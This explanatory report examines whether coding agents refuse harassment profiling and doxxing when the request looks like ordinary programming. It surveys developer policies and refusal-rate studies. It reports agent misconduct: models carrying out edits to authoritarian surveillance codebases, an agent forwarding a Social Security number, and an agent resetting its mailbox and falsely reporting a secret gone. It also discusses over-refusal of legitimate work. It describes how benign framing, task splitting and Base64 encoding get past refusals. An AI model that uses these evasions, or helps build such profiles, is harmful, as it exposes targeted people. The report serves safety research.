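# Coding agents' refusals when harassment profiling is presented as ordinary programming

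## What is harassment profiling, and what are coding agents meant to refuse?

Harassment profiling means gathering and organising information about a person in order to intimidate, expose or pursue them. It often leads to doxxing, which means publishing someone's identifying or private details without consent, usually to expose them to harm. Much of the work of building a profile is what programmers do every day for harmless reasons, such as collecting text, sorting it and storing it in searchable form. AI companies sell coding agents that do this kind of programming on request, and also train them to refuse to help with harassment. These two aims can conflict when a request for a profile looks like an ordinary software job.

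A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model (a program that generates text after training on a very large body of it) with tools that let it read and edit files and run commands. It works through a software task in a loop, choosing an action such as opening a file, receiving the result and choosing the next action, and it may repeat this dozens of times before it reports back. Refusal means the model's decision not to carry out all or part of a request. A chatbot mostly makes this decision once per message, because it answers each message with one reply. An agent can refuse at any point in the loop, and may have finished half the job before anything in the work looks wrong. The agent also leaves behind a program that the user can keep running after the conversation ends.

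A script that collects one author's public posts and stores them by date is dual-use code, meaning that it serves lawful and harmful purposes equally well. An archivist could use it to preserve the work of a writer whose site may close. Another person could run it on her own posts to see what a stranger could learn about her. A harasser could use it to find material against someone he wants to frighten. All three may need exactly the same program, so reading the code won't show which of them asked for it.

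### Why public facts can do harm together

A harasser can argue that the posts are public and he has merely put them in one place. In *Dear Chatbots*, Sherman (2026), a scholar in residence at the American privacy group EPIC, answers this argument by comparing a public record in a filing cabinet with the same record after a company has digitised it, linked it to a named person and put it up for sale. To read the paper version, a stranger had to know roughly where the person lived, visit a government building, complete the necessary steps and perhaps wait. With the linked version, the stranger needs only the person's name and perhaps an approximate age, and can be anywhere in the country. The record was always public, but people had been protected by the effort it took to find it and connect it to them, and that effort is now much smaller.

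Sherman writes that violent and abusive people have used such compiled records for decades to stalk, assault and even murder, and that the harm falls mostly on women, including women of colour, and on LGBTQIA+ people and children. More recently, people planning violence against public servants have used them too.

His subject is home addresses, but the reasoning also applies to posts, which can reveal new information when combined. An author might mention a morning run in one post and her neighbourhood in another, two years apart. Readers of either post learn very little, but someone who has all her posts in one file may be able to work out where she will be tomorrow at seven. A person auditing her own exposure therefore has to build the same collection before she can see the problem.

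### What the developers forbid

The three large developers all prohibit harassment outright, but they differ in how they treat collecting information beforehand. Those differences determine how their policies apply to the script that collects posts.

The rule closest to harassment profiling in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to assemble a dossier about anyone, or pool scattered details about them, if the aim is to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm that person. The policy gives doxxing as the example. A neighbouring rule, which doesn't mention malice, forbids users to target or track a person without consent by monitoring, among other things, their online activities, whether live or through analysis of data collected earlier. That wording is recent. According to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a law firm's summary of the changes, Anthropic announced the revised policy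 on 8 October 2026, to take effect on 12 November, and said that it had seen increasing efforts to use AI in surveillance systems aimed at political dissidents. Anthropic also forbids building or improving the surveillance capabilities of tools intended for these uses, so having an agent write the tracking program can breach the policy, whoever runs it afterwards.

OpenAI's privacy rules focus on the kind of information involved and whether the people it concerns have given permission. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November 2026, prohibit threats, intimidation and harassment. They separately prohibit attempts "to aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization". They also prohibit classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, and give profiling and inferring sensitive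 attributes as examples. These privacy rules apply even when nobody intends harm.

Google's much shorter *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids generating or distributing content that tracks or monitors people without their consent, uses personal data without legally required consent, or facilitates harassment, bullying or intimidation. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

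Two of the people who want the script are easy cases. The woman auditing her own posts has her own consent, and the harasser breaks all three policies once his purpose is known. The archivist is a harder case. Anthropic's rule on dossiers does not apply to him, since he means no harm, but its rule on tracking might, if collecting one author's posts counts as monitoring her online activities. Anthropic exempts journalism, aggregated or anonymised analysis, and tracking to which people have agreed, but not archiving. OpenAI's rules probably allow his project as long as the posts contain nothing private or sensitive, but he may be unable to check that before collecting them. Google's exception for documentary work would suit him best, but the company says only that it may grant one. An agent could therefore find some support in the rules for either refusing or helping the archivist.

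Anthropic names Claude Code among the products its policy covers. The policy also applies to developers who build on Anthropic's models and to the people who use what they build. Anthropic's page of examples for agents, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026), dates from March, before the policy was revised. It tells users not to have agents monitor individuals' online activities without notification or consent, compile profiles of people based on protected attributes, sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances, or coordinate harassment campaigns across platforms or accounts. Anthropic had earlier focused mostly on other risks from coding agents, and the first policy section it wrote in response to tools like Claude Code dealt with malicious attacks on computers and networks.

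OpenAI applies one set of policies to all its products and services, including Codex, though it does not list Codex by name. Google's policy applies only to products that refer to it. Google's *Abuse monitoring* requires users of the Gemini API, the interface through which other companies' software calls Google's models, to accept the policy, so the same prohibitions apply to coding tools built on that API.

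### Four layers that can stop a request

A usage policy is an agreement with the user and can't prevent misuse by itself, so developers rely on several layers of safeguards to enforce it. What each safeguard is meant to do is a separate question from how well it works when a user disguises the purpose of a request.

Model training comes first. The developer decides what good and bad answers look like and trains the model until it tends to give the good ones. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) instructed models to refuse requests for another person's private or sensitive details, even if those details are already online somewhere. What counts as private depends partly on context, so a model may share a mayor's office telephone number but not her personal mobile number. One worked example resembles harassment profiling in form,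 though its stated purpose is commercial. A user who wants to approach a company's employees about a partnership asks for everyone's email addresses, home addresses, telephone numbers, social security numbers and credit card details. OpenAI marks both a flat refusal and a plan to gather the details, partly with a script the model would write, as violations. The approved answer declines to supply the private details and offers a respectful way to start the conversation with the company.

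Standing instructions are text that a tool's maker places before every conversation to tell the model what the tool is for, which actions it may take and what it should decline. For example, the maker of library software might explain that users will be preserving published work, and forbid collecting material on private individuals. Such instructions can conflict with a user's request. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Chain of Command, the company's scheme for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. The scheme also covers instructions that leave details open. Agents often receive such instructions, and have to fill in the details while controlling their own effects on the outside world.

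Automated classifiers are separate programs that sort requests or outputs into permitted and suspect, either in real time or afterwards. Anthropic says that its real-time safeguards may block or limit some outputs, and that a block does not by itself mean the user has broken the rules. Google scans use of the Gemini API for violations that include harassment, and its staff also check for misuse manually. What a classifier can detect depends largely on how much it examines. A system that examines each message alone has no reason to flag a request for a script that sorts posts by date. Session-level monitoring assesses the whole session, and artifact review checks the files and programs the agent produces as well as what it says in conversation.

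Companies can act against the person by restricting their account. Anthropic may warn users it suspects of violations, slow or limit their access, or suspend or end it. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and lets users appeal. Google promises, in the enforcement notes to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, to notify users once it has confirmed a violation. Repeated violations may lead it to restrict use of the AI product or the whole Google account, and users can appeal. Account enforcement can draw on weeks of behaviour, which a model in the middle of one task usually cannot. But it is slow, and a harasser who loses his account keeps any profile he has already made. Marks & Clerk ask how Anthropic's safety teams will stop prohibited activity and whether contractual terms are a sufficient remedy.

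### Disguise, division and the two kinds of error

A harasser who expects a refusal can hide what he is doing in two ways, which the research treats separately. Benign framing means presenting a harmful request as legitimate or routine, here as a programming task. The harasser might claim to be an archivist, or give no reason and describe only the software. The agent sees the entire task but not the reason for it. Task decomposition means dividing a project into smaller requests, each of which may look harmless alone. The harasser need not lie, because no single request reveals what the project is. Better judgement of purpose could help against benign framing even within one message, but only a system that can connect the parts can detect a divided project. Harassers can also combine the two methods, so testing an agent against one is little guide to how it would handle both.

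Researchers measure failure in this area by the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a system substantially carries out. People can disagree about what counts as "substantially", since an agent may write a program but decline to run it, or do most of a task but leave out the worst part.

Developers also count over-refusal as a failure. A model over-refuses when it rejects a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, OpenAI treats it as a violation of the Model Spec to refuse, on privacy grounds, to list estate agents in a particular town with their contact details, because estate agents advertise those details so that people will contact them.

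With dual-use code, refusing legitimate users and helping harassers are linked errors. Suppose archivists and harassers send an agent the same request for the post-collecting script, with the same wording and surrounding files. If the agent refuses a share *r* of these requests, its over-refusal rate for archivists is *r* and its compliance rate for harassers is 1 − *r*, so the two rates always add up to one. Training the agent to be stricter reduces its compliance with harassers but increases over-refusal by the same amount. To lower both rates, the agent or the company behind it needs evidence besides the request itself, such as a credible explanation of the purpose, the earlier steps of the work, or the user's account history.

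## Why might an agent refuse a request in plain words but accept it as programming?

Suppose a harasser asks a coding agent to help him frighten a writer by going through everything she has posted, and the agent refuses. He then asks only for a script that collects her posts and sorts them by date, and the agent writes it. There are at least three possible explanations. The new request leaves out his purpose, so the agent may lack the information it would need to refuse. Its training may have taught it to refuse more reliably in conversation than while programming. Or it may be less likely to refuse during a programming task because its developer trained it to complete tasks, and a refusal leaves the task incomplete.

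All three explanations could be true of the same agent, but they require different remedies. If the agent lacks information, the developer has to give it better evidence about the project. If the agent had the evidence and wrote the script anyway, the problem is in its training or in what it learned to treat as success.

### Missing information

The harm in harassment profiling comes from what someone does with the profile, and the agent has to decide whether to help before that happens. OpenAI acknowledges in its account of how it writes the Model Spec that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and that it rarely knows the user's intent, what will happen to its output or what safeguards exist elsewhere.

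Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a stated purpose can matter. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that one in every 1,000 requests for the script comes from a harasser. Suppose also that 20% of harassers' requests state a hostile purpose, and that 0.01% of other people's requests appear to state one, perhaps because a novelist is describing a character. A million requests would then divide like this:

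| Request | From harassers | From everyone else | Chance that the sender is a harasser |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a hostile purpose | 200 | about 100 | about 67% |
| Leaves the purpose out | 800 | about 998,900 | about 0.08% |

Written as a formula, the calculation for a stated purpose is:

P(harasser | stated) = (0.001 × 0.20) / (0.001 × 0.20 + 0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.67

A hostile statement is 2,000 times as common among harassers as among other people, so it raises the probability that the requester is a harasser from 0.1% to about 67%. The absence of one barely changes that probability, because 80% of harassers' requests and 99.99% of everyone else's contain no hostile statement.

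An agent that refused every request with a hostile statement would turn away two harassers for each innocent user. If it also refused requests without one, it would turn away about 1,250 innocent users for each additional harasser. Accepting these ambiguous requests is therefore the better policy as long as helping one harasser does less than about 1,250 times as much damage as refusing one legitimate user. Someone who thinks of the worst stalking cases might put the damage higher and refuse everybody, while someone who thinks the harasser would easily get the script elsewhere would put it much lower.

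These numbers also affect how to interpret a test. An agent that refused every request containing a hostile statement and accepted all others would still help 80% of harassers. If researchers removed the hostile statement from every test request, the agent's compliance rate would rise to 100%, even though its judgement had not become worse.

A coding agent usually sees much more than the request, including the project's files, the user's earlier instructions and the script's output. Suppose it finds a kind of note that is 50 times as common in harassers' projects as in other people's. The probability of harassment rises from 0.08% to about 4%, which may not justify a refusal but is a good reason to ask what the script is for. A second sign of the same strength, if independent of the first, raises the probability to about 67%, the same as an outright statement would. Real signs are often related,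 so the second would usually add less. Even so, an agent that reads both notes and carries on as before has made a mistake that missing information doesn't excuse.

Harassers can also learn to hide their purpose. If only 1% of them still stated a hostile purpose, and nothing else changed, only about 9% of such statements would come from harassers. Once users know what the agent is looking for, evidence they can easily withhold or invent loses its value.

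### How developers tell models to judge intent

*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets out the values and character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Because Claude usually can't check who is writing, Anthropic advises it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message in the same context, and to choose the response that would work best as a policy for all of them. The answer depends on the stakes. Claude should decline some very dangerous tasks even if only one sender in a million would misuse the result, but may carry out other tasks even if most senders mean badly, because little harm could follow. Clear ill intent can also be a reason to withhold help that Claude would otherwise give.

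OpenAI relies more on specific rules. In one section of the Model Spec, it tells models to assume the best intentions, using the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan without dwelling on the need to justify the business ethically. Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, the model should respond accordingly when a user's bad intentions are plain. In one example, a user says that he likes to taunt a boy at school for being gay and has run out of ideas. In the approved answer, the model declines to write taunts about anyone's identity and offers to help with jokes that put nobody down.

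Most requests for a post-collecting script fall between those two examples. Under the same version, the model should respond to requests for information with both harmful and legitimate uses by giving neutral facts and leaving out detailed steps that could increase the risk. This works reasonably well for questions, since a general answer may still be useful, but less well for programming, because a general description of a script can't replace one that runs.

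OpenAI is also wary of claims that nobody can check. In another example, a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his mind about a political candidate. The model may give him general arguments but not persuasion tailored to him, even though he asked for it. OpenAI explains that if the model agreed, anyone could get around the rule by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate. The woman auditing her own posts has the same problem. She truthfully says the posts are hers, but a harasser could say so too, so her claim alone is weak evidence. Proof that she controls the account would be much stronger.

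An exception in OpenAI's October 2025 text lets models translate, summarise, classify or reformat restricted material that a user has supplied, on the grounds that the user already has it and changing its form adds very little risk. The model must not fill in missing parts or help with instructions meant for harmful activities. The exception fits harassment profiling badly because, as Sherman argued, linking and organising public records can do harm even when every item was already available. A safeguard that checks only whether the agent has added new facts would miss that harm.

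OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec several times. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to the rule on dual-use information in the December 2025 or August 2026 versions. A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company reorganised the document around five values and made faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Models have to understand what OpenAI, developers and users intend and value, not simply follow instructions to the letter.

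Intent in this sense mostly means what the user is trying to achieve. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a model that compares job offers using the user's earlier remark that he wants predictable hours, and lets him see and correct that assumption. Working out whether someone means harm is a separate task. A model that fully understood and served a harasser's goal would be more useful to him than one that took his words literally. Preventing that depends on the value of minimising harm and the rules that users cannot override.

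*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, compares the October 2026 version with the previous one and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. The order of authority is fundamentally the same. But when OpenAI explains the purpose of its highest-level rules, it now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information and less on preventing physical harm. Thezvi regrets this change, but it may help prevent harassment profiling. In the October 2025 version, the rule protecting privacy was already at the highest level, while the rule against abuse was a default that users could override in some circumstances, such as by asking the model to make fun of them.

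Thezvi also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* may show what he means. The model is to write a birthday invitation without mentioning that the user's friend Leo has recently stopped drinking. This protects someone absent from the conversation, as a profiled person would be, but hardly anyone would argue for the opposite answer, whereas the archivist's request is much harder to settle.

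### Uneven training

Guidance of this kind helps only if the model applies it to code as well as conversation. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early reason to doubt this, a problem it called mismatched generalisation. A language model first learns from a huge range of text, then gets much narrower training in what to refuse, so it may be able to carry out requests in forms that the refusal training never covered. For example, some models of the time would answer a harmful question written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols, after refusing the same question in English.

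Ordinary code is far less unusual than Base64, and developers have had years to improve their training, but a milder form of the problem could remain. If an agent learned to refuse harassment mainly from conversations in which someone expressed hostility, it may have learned to react more to hostile language than to the prospect of harm to a person. It could then accept a project whose files contain clear evidence of harassment, even though it would refuse if the same evidence appeared in a chat.

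OpenAI admits that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave unexpectedly in situations unlike those it was trained on, and that no training process can cover every situation. Deliberative alignment, in which developers train a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, helps but isn't a complete solution. In October 2026, CNA reported that OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the revised Model Spec, and that it was exploring new ways to train them in its principles. These general admissions make uneven training plausible, but they don't show that refusals of harassment fail more often in code.

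A case from February 2026 suggests the opposite. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents their own email accounts, storage and access to a chat server, and let them run commands on a computer. Over two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The agents were general assistants, though they could write and run code. Some used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and others used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run).

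Shapira asked one of the agents to send her an email with a forged sender address, so that it would appear to come from her own account. She flattered the agent and presented the task as a test of its technical skill. The agent refused, explaining that forging sender addresses is unethical, often illegal and the basis of phishing. It kept refusing when the researchers told it that this was an experiment, that nobody would be hurt, that they were not impersonating anyone and that the exercise was permitted.

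A technical framing doesn't always overcome a refusal. But this is a single case, and Shapira and colleagues don't say which agent or model was involved. They warn that their experiments were simple, without the scale or variety needed for robust results, and that a failed attack may succeed later. Several of the researchers tried and failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one found a way. The request also differed from harassment profiling because the forgery was part of the task, so none of the new explanations could hide it. A request to sort posts by date contains nothing comparable for an agent to recognise.

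Hiding harmful instructions in Base64 worked on some models in 2023, but it failed in another of the study's tests. A researcher gave an agent a false announcement to publish to other agents, with harmful instructions encoded in Base64. The agent decoded the text, recognised what the instructions would do and refused. It also refused when the researcher put similar instructions in an image, and when he falsely claimed to have switched off its safety settings.

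In the same study, an agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number, but when the researcher asked it to forward the whole email thread, it did so without removing the number. Missing information can't explain this failure, because the agent had access to the number both times. It protected the number only when the request mentioned it. This happened with email, so it isn't evidence about programming, but it shows that a refusal can depend more on the wording of a request than on what the requester will receive.

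### Pressure to finish

An agent's training to complete tasks may also conflict with its training to refuse some of them. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt called this kind of conflict competing objectives and gave it as the other main reason safety training failed. Long programming jobs could make the conflict worse. If a sign of harassment appears at the fortieth step, the agent has to abandon nearly finished work, rather than just decline the job at the start. By then, most of its context may be about a failed test or a missing file, and the next step is to fix that problem.

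OpenAI's new guidance treats a related pressure as a real risk. Clubic describes an example from the October 2026 Model Spec in which a user tells an agent to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means. The airline's customer service says it makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The agent must not invent a death in the family, and should instead admit that it has failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. The example sets out how a model should behave when it can complete a task only by doing something wrong, but doesn't show how often models behave that way.

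OpenAI's guidance on side effects is less useful here. In September 2025 the company began telling agents to limit and disclose the unwanted effects of their work, especially irreversible ones. Infobae reports that the October 2026 revision made this a user-level principle, and thezvi says users can explicitly override principles at that level. Letting users override it makes sense when their own files are at risk, but in harassment profiling the user wants the effects, which fall on someone else.

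*Agents of Chaos* provides mixed evidence about how strongly agents are driven to finish tasks. In one case, an agent trying to keep a secret had no tool for deleting the email that contained it. It reset its whole email account and reported that the secret was gone, though the data could still be recovered. In another, a researcher kept telling an agent that its amends for a privacy breach were inadequate, and the agent offered larger and larger concessions, finally agreeing to leave the server. Shapira and colleagues suspect that training to be helpful and to respond to distress made this possible. But they were surprised by how readily the agents stopped to ask for detailed instructions, even after being told to act on their own. A strong drive to finish should have made that rarer.

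### Telling the explanations apart

If agents refuse a harmful request less often after someone rewrites it as programming, that fits all three explanations, because the rewriting often removes the hostile purpose, replaces conversation with technical language and gives the agent a longer job all at once. Researchers would have to change these separately to tell the explanations apart.

Researchers could test whether the agent lacks information by keeping the programming task the same but restoring its stated purpose, for instance in the project's notes. If the agent then refuses, it probably didn't know the purpose before. They have run a broadly similar test on projects split into separate requests, restoring the full context that the split had hidden.

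Testing whether uneven training is the cause requires giving the agent the same evidence of harassment in a conversation and in the files of a software project. If it refuses less often in the project, missing information can't be the reason. Researchers could also show the same files to a fresh copy of the model and ask only whether the project looks harmful. If the copy recognises the danger but the agent still writes the program, the agent has failed to use something it was able to work out. This check is imperfect because the question prompts the copy to look for danger.

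To test whether pressure to finish makes an agent less likely to refuse, researchers could introduce the same sign of harassment at the start of some jobs and near the end of others. Fewer refusals near the end would suggest that it does, but the agent might also have lost track of the sign among so much other text. Comparing these jobs with ones that contain equally long but unrelated text, and little completed work, would help separate the two explanations.

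All of these tests need many repetitions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, yet Doug refused and Mira complied. Mira later said that it had trusted the research setting more, while Doug had treated the request as a threat regardless. Testing only one of them would have given a researcher the wrong idea of how the model behaves.

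## How do refusal rates change when a harmful request is presented as code?

The effect of benign framing is the difference between how often agents refuse openly harmful requests and how often they refuse requests for the same harm presented as programming tasks. Anthropic publishes figures for openly prohibited requests to its coding agent, but they concern computer security, not harassment. The most striking figures for disguised requests come from a test about political repression. Together, these figures suggest that agents refuse most programming requests that are openly harmful, but very few when only the surrounding files reveal the harm.

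### Requests that break the rules openly

In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports testing models in Claude Code on 61 security requests that violate its usage policy, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses. It ran each request ten times. In a separate test, it gave the models control of a computer in a closed-off environment and asked them to carry out 112 harmful tasks.

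| Model | Prohibited coding requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |

Haiku 4.5 is an older model, and the other four were current in early October 2026. Each of those four refused fewer than nine in ten of the prohibited coding requests. Their highest and lowest refusal rates differ by 7.5 percentage points, or four to five requests out of 61, so a slightly different selection of requests might change their order.

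An average over ten runs also doesn't show whether compliance is spread evenly across requests or concentrated in a few. If Haiku 5.5 had the same 15.7% chance of complying with every prohibited request on each attempt, ten attempts at a single request would produce at least one compliance about 82% of the time. If it instead reached the same average by always complying with a few requests and always refusing the rest, repeating a request would change nothing. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing how results vary across requests.

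Haiku 5.5 refused more prohibited requests than Haiku 4.5, and it also helped with more of the permitted requests for legitimate security work (98.9%, compared with 88.7%). The share of prohibited requests that a model helped with and the share of permitted requests that it refused add up to about 45% for Haiku 4.5 and about 17% for Haiku 5.5. If the prohibited and permitted requests had been identical, as a harasser's and an archivist's may be, the total would have been 100% for both models. Haiku 5.5 could improve on both measures only because the two sets of requests differ in ways that a model can detect. Its better results therefore don't show that it would do any better with a script that is equally useful to a harasser and an archivist.

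Opus 5.5 shows that there can still be a trade-off between the two errors even when the requests differ. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on tests before its release, of the models compared, it helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate and refused malicious requests at the lowest rate.

All these figures describe the models without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products, so customers may see more refusals than the table shows. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, when a classifier flags a request, the conversation may end or a less capable model may take over. Anthropic tested these takeovers for security, biology and AI research. Profiling a private person falls outside those fields, so the tests give little indication of whether the product would catch a profile that the model had agreed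 to build.

The coding test has no harassment category. The computer tasks come closer, because one of their three areas is surveillance and collecting people's data without permission. The other two are creating and spreading harmful content, and abuse at scale. Anthropic's summary gives a single refusal rate for all three. The model operates a computer in these tasks but doesn't necessarily write a program.

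Anthropic also tests tracking and surveillance in multi-turn conversations, and found that Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 on these tests. Claude Sonnet 5 did about as well as its predecessor on its version of the tests, but Anthropic noticed that it raised concerns earlier, for instance by asking what a requested item was for before starting work. If a coding agent did the same, the archivist could explain his purpose, while the harasser would have to invent one.

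Newer models have come out since October. On 9 November, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has stronger safeguards for security and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. After reading the system card, thezvi noted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that there was some slippage in the general safeguard scores, though most of the rates were still very high. He suspected that the model was often right and the scoring rules wrong.

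### Seventy models and 509 programming requests

An earlier study tested many more models and recorded what they did when they didn't refuse. In *Code Red!*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) wrote 509 harmful programming requests by hand, in 26 subcategories of copyright, malware, and unfair or dangerous uses. They sent the requests to 70 models through a service that hosts many companies' models, leaving out the most expensive ones. The models did not have the tools and project files that a coding agent would have.

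Three researchers sorted 1,000 of the responses into four groups: refusals, harmless information offered instead of what the user wanted, harmful answers with a warning, and harmful answers without one. They agreed with each other almost perfectly. They then trained a classifier on their decisions to sort the remaining responses. Agreement between the classifier and the researchers was lower, at about 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

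The models' responses varied greatly with the kind of harm. When requests concerned copyright, the models seldom refused outright and gave harmless information in almost half of their responses. When requests concerned malware, they mostly refused or answered with a warning. But some malware requests succeeded far more often, including those for programs that let an intruder control someone else's computer, which got a harmful answer close to half the time.

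Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that describing an illicit use may not have been enough to make the models refuse requests for remote-control software, because such software has many legitimate uses, such as technical support. If they are right, a stated purpose can have much less effect on whether models refuse when the tool itself is familiar and respectable. This matters for harassment profiling because a script that collects and sorts posts is even more familiar.

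Their subcategories include spyware and phishing, but not harassment, stalking or doxxing. They also discarded requests that could have both harmful and harmless uses, because they wanted to know how models respond when the harm is clear. That makes their results easier to interpret, but it leaves out the ambiguity that a disguised request for a profile depends on.

The study provides a little evidence on whether developers train models less thoroughly to refuse harmful programming requests. If they do, models built for code might give harmful answers most often. Al-Kaswan and colleagues ranked 70 models, including three built for code, by how rarely they gave a harmful answer without a warning. The three came 20th, 49th and 62nd. The researchers concluded that these models did not stand out, but three models are too few to settle the question.

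Larger models tended to give fewer harmful answers, but the correlation was weak (−0.27). Size may not be the cause, since an organisation that can afford to train a very large model can probably also afford more safety training.

Many of the 70 models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, are now several generations old, so their rates are weak evidence about current agents. Al-Kaswan and colleagues also didn't ask for the same harmful results in ordinary conversation, so nobody can tell from their figures whether presenting a request as programming made the models more compliant.

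### From direct requests to routine edits

In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andy Hall compared different ways of making a harmful request. He drew on the methods of past authoritarian regimes to write 138 scenarios in which someone seeks undue power over others. The scenarios include mass surveillance, disinformation, hiding an AI model's safety problems from inspectors, and using a company's user data to find and target its critics.

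In March 2026 he tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. His prompts had six levels of difficulty. At the lowest level he asked directly for what he wanted, and at the highest he asked for an ordinary change to a program. The levels in between included euphemistic requests, conversations over several turns and requests based on documents.

AI models scored the responses out of five, and Hall rotated the scorers so that no model scored its own work. He counted a score of four or more as resistance, meaning that the model refused or meaningfully resisted the harmful part of the request. His resistance rate is therefore a little broader than a refusal rate.

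Claude and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini resisted most. Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. Euphemistic wording made all the models somewhat more compliant. Spreading the request over several turns did not affect Claude or GPT-5.4, but it made Grok much less resistant, and DeepSeek complied with every request. GPT-5.4 also resisted every request based on documents, while Claude resisted somewhat fewer.

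At the highest level, Hall asked for small technical changes to a codebase, the set of files that make up a program. The requests sounded innocuous, but the files made the program's authoritarian purpose obvious. All five models complied with almost all of these requests. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning its purpose. Opus 4.6 added record-keeping to a program that gave worse answers to people it had identified as critics of a company. Gemini improved functions in a program that rewarded social media posts that favoured a company and punished posts that criticised how the company was governed.

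Hall found a few exceptions at the codebase level. In one, Opus 4.6 made the change he asked for but told him it had a significant concern. In another, which he calls very rare, it refused to improve code for identifying political dissidents and targeting them for disruption. That example is the closest to harassment profiling of those he published from this level. The refusal might mean that models recognise danger to people more easily than damage to public debate, but one case isn't enough to establish that.

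Hall's scenarios are about critics, dissidents or protest organisers as groups, and none starts with one named person whom the user wants to frighten. The two kinds of harm overlap, since a program that finds dissidents produces a list of individuals. But Hall's codebases contained obvious warning signs, such as a system for scoring citizens, while the only sign in a private harasser's project may be somebody's name on a folder.

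### What changed besides the framing

Hall's lowest and highest levels differ in the size of the request as well as its framing. A user who directly asks a model to design a surveillance system wants something that doesn't yet exist, while a user who asks it to fix a bug already has the system and wants a small improvement. The model contributes much less in the second case and might reasonably be more willing to help, just as Anthropic's constitution advises Claude to weigh how much harm could follow. Some of the drop in resistance may therefore reflect the smaller request rather than a better disguise.

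A fairer test would give the model the same task in both cases. Hall could ask a model to fix the bug and state the database's purpose in the request, then compare its answer with the one it gives when the purpose appears only in the files. If the model refused in the first case and complied in the second, the size of the job couldn't explain the difference.

Results for Opus 4.6 suggest that programming by itself doesn't undo a model's refusals. The model resisted all of Hall's direct requests and refused about 83% of the malicious requests in Anthropic's own Claude Code test, but it went along with nearly all the edits to Hall's authoritarian codebases. The Claude Code test and the codebase edits both involved programming, but the requests themselves were malicious in Anthropic's test, while the danger in Hall's was in the files. The comparison is rough because one test was about computer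 security and the other about political repression, and the researchers scored them differently. Even so, such a large gap would be surprising if models simply stopped refusing harmful requests whenever a task involved code.

Missing information doesn't explain Hall's results well, because he deliberately put the evidence in the files. The exceptions also show that Opus 4.6 could sometimes recognise it. When a model expresses a significant concern and then finishes the job, showing it more of the project would achieve little, and its developer needs to change how the model acts on its own judgement. When a model raises no concern, it may have noticed nothing, or it may have noticed and carried on without saying so. Hall concludes that models "currently cannot evaluate the systems they contribute to", but his results show only that they mostly didn't act on such an evaluation. Asking a fresh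 copy of each model what the codebase was for would show which models could recognise its purpose.

He recommends that developers train models to pay more attention to the codebases they edit. He also takes seriously the objections that a model often can't distinguish oppression from ordinary administration, and that elected governments, not AI companies, should decide what officials may build. If models refused everything that sounded open to abuse, they would be useless for most legitimate institutional work. He proposes giving models the ability to recognize what they are building, and letting laws, contracts and democratic institutions determine when they should act on it. Harassment profiling is less contentious because no public institution needs to decide whether a man may frighten a writer, and the large developers' policies already forbid it. The difficulty is mostly in recognizing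 that a user is doing it.

Better evidence for uneven training comes from a different kind of agent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* reports that Anthropic ran pilot tests in which Opus 4.6 operated ordinary programs through their windows and menus. Anthropic found some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer when the model only exchanged text, and concluded that its standard training was probably less effective when the model operated programs this way. Opus 4.5 had produced similar results. The Decoder infers that models learn to refuse in conversation but that this training doesn't fully transfer to using tools.

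That finding concerns screens and spreadsheets, so it can't explain what happens in a codebase, but it does show that the setting can matter even when the model stays the same. Developers also seem able to narrow the gap between settings. Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6% of harmful computer tasks, up from 58.9% for Haiku 4.5 and almost equal to its own refusal rate for coding.

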